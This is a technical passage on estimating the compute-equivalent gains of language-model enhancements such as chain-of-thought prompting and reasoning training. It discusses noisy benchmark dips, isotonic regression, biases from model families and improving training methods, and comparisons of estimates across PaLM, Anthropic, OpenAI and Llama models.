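This matters less for a CEG than for forecasting. Each per-token accuracy corresponds to exactly one exact-match score, so with perfect measurements both columns give the same matching compute. But exact-match scores near zero are almost impossible to measure. If an enhancement raises the smallest model's per-token accuracy from 60% to 70%, its CEG is 2.6, but the model's exact-match score rises only from 0.004% to 0.08%. On a 1,000-question benchmark, the enhanced model would most likely get zero or one question right, so nobody could tell that the enhancement had worked.

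Some jumps remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already checked three text-generation tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found jumps under every available measure, including several that give partial credit. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also objects that scores still change abruptly on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

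Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raised a more basic objection to measuring performance on multiple-choice questions by the probability of the correct option, as some researchers had done. That probability often improves smoothly, but a model can raise the probabilities of the wrong options just as much, in which case it is no better at telling the correct option from the wrong ones.

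They also criticized the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options (lower is better). On four-option questions, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model uses the question. A baseline curve fitted to such a measure could improve steadily with compute while the models learned nothing about the task.

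According to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues concluded that abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous measures can't remove this tipping point. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) takes a middle position that seems right on this evidence, which is that a well-chosen measure reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

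### Checking whether a dip is real

The easiest things to check are the answer key, the prompt and the code that extracts answers, since a mistake in any of them can produce a flat or falling curve. After that, testing the models on more questions can show whether a dip is noise. For a fall of two percentage points from about 30% to be statistically significant, both models need to answer about 1,900 questions, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their results.

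Testing on more questions won't show whether one of the models had an unlucky training run. Checking that requires training with several seeds or, with less compute, averaging scores over late checkpoints. If the dip remains after both adding questions and checking for an unlucky run, plain scores do fall there, and no smoothing method can recover a unique matching compute.

### Isotonic regression

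If the dip is probably noise, isotonic regression can remove it without assuming a particular curve. It finds the scores that never decrease with compute and are closest to the measured ones by least squares. The usual procedure goes through the models from smallest to largest, replaces any score that is lower than the one before, along with that earlier score, with the average of the two, and keeps merging until no decrease remains.

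| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Measured score | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 30% | 30% |
| 10²¹ | 38% | 35% |
| 10²² | 34% | 35% |
| 10²³ | 33% | 35% |
| 10²⁴ | 55% | 55% |

In this invented example, 34% is below 38%, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 36%. The next score, 33%, is below 36%, so all three become their average, 35%. This is between the neighboring scores, 30% and 55%, so the procedure stops.

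If an enhancement raises the 10^22 FLOP model's score to 45%, linear interpolation between the fitted points gives a matching compute of 10^23.5 FLOP and a CEG of 32. Using the measured points would have given 35, so the smoothing has little effect here.

For smaller gains, the CEG can be very sensitive to the enhanced score, because the fit replaces a dip with a flat stretch. An enhanced score of 36% gives a CEG of 11, and 34%, the base model's own score, gives 0.06. At exactly 35%, any CEG from 0.1 to 10 fits. Isotonic regression is therefore useful only when the enhanced score is above or below the flat stretch by more than the noise in the scores. It also assumes that the true plain scores never fall as model size increases, which is in doubt on a benchmark like AQuA.

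### Using a continuous measure

A continuous measure can reveal a trend that accuracy is too coarse to show. For multiple-choice questions, a sensible measure is the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of all the options. This addresses part of Du and colleagues' objection, because the measure doesn't change when every option's probability rises by the same factor. It can still improve when a model's guesses become better calibrated, as the Brier score can.

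The enhanced model must be scored on the same measure, which rules out majority voting and verification. Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics are a poor fit for chain-of-thought prompting because the expert's solution already contains the reasoning that the prompting is supposed to elicit.

For multiple-choice questions, chain-of-thought prompting is easier to score. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question and recorded the probability of each answer option after each piece. One could average the correct option's probability over the 100 samples and compare it with that of the plain models. On AQuA, this would show whether the larger model was really worse or just gave a wrong option slightly more probability on a few questions.

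The result might still be hard to interpret because Lanham and colleagues' main model was fine-tuned as a chat assistant, which can distort its probabilities. If the probability of the correct option also fell with size, the CEG would still be meaningless.

### Dropping models near chance

Krajewski and colleagues leave out models that score within five points of chance, which removes the flat start of a curve. This assumes that the excluded models differ only by noise and that the rest follow one trend. Even if the base model's score is dropped from the fit, its compute is still the denominator of the compute-equivalent gain.

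This doesn't help with AQuA, because both models would stay in. The larger one scores 28%, eight points above chance, and the smaller one scores even higher. Dropping a model just because it scores lower than expected would also be wrong, because removing the points that don't fit the trend makes almost any set of scores look smooth, and the error bars would be far too narrow.

### Reporting every match or none

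If a real dip remains, the report should give every matching compute value within the range of the plain models. In the earlier example, that means CEGs of 0.32 and 4.6, with a note that only the second involves a larger model. If the plain scores are flat or only fall, it's better to give no CEG than to write "infinite" or 0.05.

The raw scores are still informative in those cases. On AQuA, chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score from 28% to 43%, while the score without it did not improve between 52 and 175 billion parameters. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommend that future work focus mostly on trends in raw performance, though they see some value in CEGs for small, local changes.

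## How much the answer depends on the model family

### Chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM and on Anthropic's models

Davidson and colleagues published two estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting, about 9 on Google's PaLM models and about 1.5 on Anthropic's. With PaLM, they got about 9 on two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and MAWPS, because the prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. They got the same figure on a set of commonsense questions about sports. On a task that involves joining letters from several words, the prompting helped even the 8-billion-parameter model more than scaling to 540 billion did, so the gain there was above 67.

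Their second estimate uses Lanham and colleagues' scores for Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. The gains on seven datasets range from 1.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, to 2 on HellaSwag, and their geometric mean is 1.5. (The eighth dataset is AQuA, with its meaningless 0.05.)

The high PaLM figures come from tasks that are not among the seven Anthropic datasets, which mostly test knowledge and common sense. The gap therefore doesn't show that the prompting is worth six times as much on PaLM. Davidson and colleagues give this difference in tasks as one reason for the gap, since chain-of-thought prompting helps most with symbolic and mathematical problems.

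The PaLM models were also undertrained at the top of the range, and the correction described earlier lowers the estimate from 9 to about 5. On a log scale, that accounts for about a third of the gap between 9 and 1.5.

The method of estimation also differs. The PaLM figures are ratios between pairs of model sizes, so the smallest gain they can show for the 62-billion-parameter model is 8.7. Where the prompting achieved less than that, Davidson and colleagues say only that the improvement was smaller. The Anthropic figures are interpolations, and they include every dataset, however small the gain. If Davidson and colleagues had compared pairs of Anthropic models instead, they would have found no lower bound for any of the seven datasets, because the two models differ in size by a factor of 3.4 and every gain was 2 or less.

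Model size probably explains little of the difference on the math problems, even though the prompting usually helps larger models more. If Anthropic trained its 52-billion-parameter model on about 20 tokens per parameter, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP used to train PaLM 62B.

Lifland and colleagues needed a single estimate of the gain for an average task and chose 3, which lies between the two estimates. That may be a reasonable guess for a forecast, but nobody measured a gain of 3 on either model family.

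### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

Reasoning training allows a closer comparison between model families, because OpenAI and Anthropic both used it and Epoch AI compared the results on the same benchmarks. For OpenAI, Epoch compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high effort, and o3 at high effort. It used GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH), and OTIS Mock AIME (a set of competition problems). The estimated compute-equivalent gains were on the order of 10, including the figure of roughly 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond described at the start.

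Epoch also compared two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length in a mode called extended thinking. The gains were again between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Neither company has said exactly which base model it used for its reasoning model. Epoch considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, which would change the denominator of the compute-equivalent gain.

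The Claude estimate needs a stronger assumption, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Epoch bases this on Anthropic's description of the new model, when used without extended thinking, as an "upgraded version" of the old one. An upgrade could include other changes, such as better fine-tuning data, and their effects would be counted as gains from reasoning training.

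Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, which makes its answers roughly 20 to 60 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't include the compute needed to generate these extra tokens, just as it doesn't for majority voting. The gain also depends on the token budget the developer sets for thinking, and larger budgets tended to give larger gains.

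Epoch tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking by dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 means a factor of about 3.2 from each. The estimate for extended thinking is more reliable because it compares the same model with and without it. The estimate for training includes everything that changed between Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

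Epoch left out Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok because it had too few data points to fit a good curve, Llama because it had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini because there were no compute estimates for it. DeepSeek had also partly trained V3, the natural base model for its reasoning model R1, on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so the base model already contained some of the enhancement.

The two remaining families are both closed, so their training compute and base models are uncertain. Their central estimates are both near 10, which is encouraging, but they share these weaknesses and came from the same method.

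The gain depended about as much on the benchmark as on the developer. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had larger gains on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while Claude had larger gains on MATH Level 5. Epoch found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement, a gain of about 1, on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

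### One improvement measured against five slopes

Later data make it possible to hold the improvement fixed and change only the model family that supplies the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model one number, $C_m$. The method resembles the item-response fits described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

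Within a family, they fitted a straight line relating the index to training compute $F$:

$$C_m = k\ln F + b.$$

If an enhancement raises the index by $\Delta$, its compute-equivalent gain is therefore $e^{\Delta/k}$. (The logarithm here is natural, so $k$ is the rise for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, and the slope per tenfold increase is $2.3k$.)

The index rises by 0.51 from GPT-4o (1.77) to o1 at high effort (2.28), and by 0.25 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget (2.22). The table combines these two rises with each of the published slopes.

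| Models that supply the slope | $k$ | CEG, GPT-4o to o1 | CEG, Claude 3.5 to 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 17 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 13 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 70 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 30 | 5.3 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 10 | 3.1 |

The gain for o1 ranges from 13 to 70 depending only on which of the four families is the baseline, since o1 and GPT-4o stay the same. None of these families contains o1, so the table doesn't show what reasoning training would do for a Llama model.

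LLaMA 3.1 has the flattest slope. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it but found no clear reason to exclude it. Overtraining of the smaller models can't explain the flat slope, because it would have made the slope steeper. Each LLaMA fit uses only four models, so chance may account for some of the spread in slopes.

The Claude gains are all lower than Epoch's central estimate of 10. One likely reason is that Epoch used three science and mathematics benchmarks, where reasoning helps a lot, while the index covers many kinds of task. The two reasoning models are only 0.06 apart on the index, so most of the difference between the two columns comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet starting well ahead of GPT-4o.

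The last row has the steepest slope and the lowest gains. Ho and colleagues expected a steeper slope there, because the pooled models differ in their training methods as well as their compute.

### The bias when larger models also have better methods

A developer's larger models usually come later, so they tend to have better data, architectures and training recipes. Fitting a curve of score against compute to these models attributes all of the improvement to compute. This makes scaling look more effective than it is, so the estimated compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is too low. Epoch mentions this risk for its own estimate.

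The size of the bias follows from one assumption. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute comes with methods that are $10^g$ times as efficient, meaning that they reach a given score with $10^g$ times less compute. The base model has compute $C$, and the fitted curve reaches the enhanced score at $C'$. A plain model at $C'$ would have better methods than the base model, by a factor of $(C'/C)^g$. To reach the same score with the base model's own methods, a developer would need that much more compute again:

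$$C'_{\text{fixed}} = C'\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{g}.$$

Dividing by $C$ gives

$$\text{CEG}_{\text{fixed}} = (\text{CEG}_{\text{fitted}})^{1+g}, \qquad \log\text{CEG}_{\text{fitted}} = \frac{\log\text{CEG}_{\text{fixed}}}{1+g}.$$

For example, suppose scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute with fixed methods, and $g$ is 0.5. Scores across the developer's actual models then rise by 15 points per tenfold increase. An enhancement that adds 15 points gets a fitted gain of 10, but matching it with fixed methods would take $10^{1.5}$ (about 32) times the compute.

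| $g$ | Fitted 3 | Fitted 10 | Fitted 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 18 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 10,000 |

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, as long as the curve passes through the base model and better methods act like extra compute at every scale. The value of $g$ can also be negative. PaLM's largest model used its compute less efficiently than the middle one, which is equivalent to a $g$ of about −0.25 between them.

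The compute-equivalent gain is 32, because its definition holds methods fixed. The fitted value of 10 is still meaningful, but it means that the enhancement is worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute combined with the better methods that usually accompanied such an increase.

### How large the bias is likely to be

To estimate $g$, one can divide the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in compute, both on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their small-scale experiments and literature estimates and put efficiency growth at about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023, measured against LSTMs. They also cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the compute of notable models. These figures give

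$$g = \frac{\log 2.1}{\log 4.1} \approx 0.53.$$

The estimates used earlier imply that OpenAI's compute grew at a similar rate, by a factor of about 4.4 a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

However, much of that efficiency growth came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, and every GPT model is a Transformer. The total factor is about 3,360, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to this switch. Dividing the total by 352 leaves a factor of about 9.5 over the six years from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5 times a year, which gives a $g$ of 0.27.

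This is probably too low for benchmark scores, because it leaves out better data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Published estimates of these gains are up to 3 times for data and 1.68 times for tokenizers, but Gundlach and colleagues consider them highly uncertain. Including both at full value would raise $g$ to about 0.46.

Comparing slopes on the capability index gives another estimate of $g$. Within the three LLaMA families, where the methods stay the same, the average slope $k$ is 0.168. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line to the index of the best models over time and found a break in April 2024, before o1 and other reasoning models arrived. Until then, the index rose by 0.352 a year. If these models' compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the slope was 0.25 per unit of log compute, or 1.49 times the within-family slope, so $g$ is 0.49.

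| How $g$ is estimated | $g$ | Fixed-method value of a fitted 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains since 2012 | 0.53 | 34 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the switch to Transformers | 0.27 | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues, best models before April 2024 against single families | 0.49 | 31 |
| Ho and colleagues, all models against single families | 0.31 | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues, efficiency growth of 6 times a year | 1.27 | 190 |

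The fourth row compares the slope for all models, 0.22, with 0.168. The bias is smaller in this row because the full set includes many small recent models, which makes compute and release date less correlated. The two are more closely correlated across one developer's successive flagship models, so a curve through those models probably has a larger bias.

The last row uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate of efficiency growth. Their data include reasoning models such as GPT-5, so correcting a reasoning gain with this estimate would count part of the enhancement twice. They also find it highly uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50 times a year.

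For OpenAI's models, a $g$ between 0.27 and 0.53 would raise Epoch's estimate from 9 to between 16 and 29. But GPT-4o may cause an error in the opposite direction. It came out more than a year after GPT-4, and if its methods were better than the curve implies for its compute, its plain score would already lie above the curve. If matching that score on the curve takes twice GPT-4o's compute, a factor of 2 in the 9 would have nothing to do with reasoning. With a $g$ of 0.5, the corrected gain would then be $4.5^{1.5}$, or about 9.5, because the two errors would almost cancel. Calculating the gain for plain GPT-4o would show whether this happens, since the result should be 1 if GPT-4o lies on the curve.

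### Whether later generations stay on the same curve

The bias also varies between benchmarks, because methods have improved faster for some skills than for others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to earlier models still hold for later ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid relating the base model's pretraining compute to the score that 98% of fine-tuned models should fall below. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025 and checked each period's curve against the next period's models.

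On four benchmarks, including GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the share of later models scoring below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many later models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test IFEval. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

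On that benchmark, most of the improvement was among the models with the most compute. This makes the curve steeper, as a positive $g$ would. An enhancement measured on mathematics against a curve spanning several generations is therefore likely to look weaker than it is. Two of Epoch's three benchmarks, Mock AIME and MATH Level 5, test mathematics.

The stability on the other benchmarks offers limited reassurance, because this test doesn't separate good curves from bad ones very sharply. A flat line that ignores compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The test also counts how many models exceed the curve but doesn't measure how far the curve has moved along the compute axis, which is what matters for a gain.

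These curves also describe models after fine-tuning, so they can't serve as the baseline for an enhancement. Plain pretrained models score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

Parameter count is a poor proxy for compute when a comparison spans several generations of models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best MMLU-Pro score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% over the period they studied, although scores at a given level of compute barely changed. This is probably because developers now train models of a given size on far more text.

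### A single family against a pooled fit on HumanEval

Lifland and colleagues' HumanEval data show how pooling model families affects a real baseline curve. Their eleven models include four sizes of Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table compares their pooled sigmoid with one fitted in the same way to the Llama models alone and one drawn through the two OpenAI models. All three curves run from 0% to 100%. The last column gives the gain for an enhancement that doubles the odds of a correct answer, for example by raising a score from 20% to 33%.

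| Models in the fit | Increase in the odds per tenfold compute | CEG for doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7B to 65B | 2.1 times | 8 |
| All eleven | 3.2 times | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4.1 times | 3.1 |

Pooling halves the gain compared with using Llama alone. Improving methods would cause a difference in this direction, since the Llama models share one recipe and the pooled curve ends at GPT-4. But HumanEval is a small benchmark, and the Llama slope is about 1.7 standard errors below the pooled one, so the difference could be due to chance. Moving the Llama slope by one standard error changes the gain from 8 to either 5 or 20, depending on the direction.

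The OpenAI curve is even steeper. GPT-4 came later than GPT-3.5 and probably used better methods. The compute figures for both models are also rough, and GPT-4's score depends heavily on the test set-up.

Pooling causes a second and larger problem, because models from different families lie far above or below the shared curve. PaLM 540B took slightly more compute than the estimate for GPT-3.5 but scored 26% against 48%. With actual compute in the denominator, the pooled curve gives these gains to models that have no enhancement at all:

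| Model without an enhancement | HumanEval score | Gain from the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | 1.7 |
| Llama 65B | 23.7% | 0.72 |
| PaLM 540B | 26.2% | 0.20 |

The same useless enhancement would have an estimated compute-equivalent gain 24 times as large on GPT-J as on PaLM 540B. An enhancement that raised PaLM's score from 26% to 44% would have a gain of only 1. Fitting the curve to Llama alone gives the four Llama models gains between 0.6 and 1.4.

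This affects the estimate for LATS, the agent scaffold. The pooled curve gives a gain of 84 for GPT-3.5 with LATS, but plain GPT-3.5 accounts for a factor of 1.7 of that. The sigmoid through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives a gain of 25. Both figures are extrapolations, since GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than the average result for plain GPT-4.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own compute-equivalent gains, which can't account for differences in training data between models. Developers often don't publish enough detail to correct for those differences.

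A compromise is to fit all the families together but give each its own intercept:

$$p = a_{\text{family}} + b\log_{10}C.$$

A regression can give each model family its own intercept while using all the families to estimate a shared slope. A family with only one model doesn't affect that slope, so PaLM 540B would no longer distort it. Ho and colleagues do something similar when they average the slopes of separate families. Fitting a shared slope assumes that the families' true slopes are equal, which should be checked first. It also doesn't remove the bias that arises when methods improve within a family, as they did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

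### Repeating the estimate on a second family

Anyone estimating a compute-equivalent gain should repeat the calculation on a second model family and report both results. The repeat should apply the enhancement to a base model from the second family and fit a separate curve to that family's scores without the enhancement. The benchmark, prompts and scoring code should stay the same. The two base models should have similar compute and similar scores without the enhancement, or a difference in scale could look like a difference between families.

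At least one of the families should have published compute and a single training recipe, so that improvements in training methods don't bias its curve. If the main estimate uses a closed developer's successive releases, the second estimate should use an open family whose models were all trained the same way. Several of the families listed earlier meet these requirements.

Some enhancements can't be transferred to a second model family, because the developer keeps the method secret or the second family's models are too weak to use it. One can still recalculate the gain with another family's slope, as in the table for o1, and label the result as based on a borrowed slope. The slope should come from the same benchmark and a similar range of scores.

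If the two gains differ by more than their error bars, the headline should include both. For chain-of-thought prompting, "at least 9 on GSM8K with PaLM, and 1.2 to 2 on seven other datasets with Anthropic's models" is more useful than an average of 3, because readers can see which figure is closer to their own model and task.

If the two gains agree, that is good evidence against a problem specific to one family, such as a badly trained model at one end of the curve. It is weaker evidence about families in general, because two families can agree by chance. The spread between them shouldn't be turned into a 95% interval, because with only two values the standard error would be multiplied by 12.7, as it was for the line through three PaLM models.
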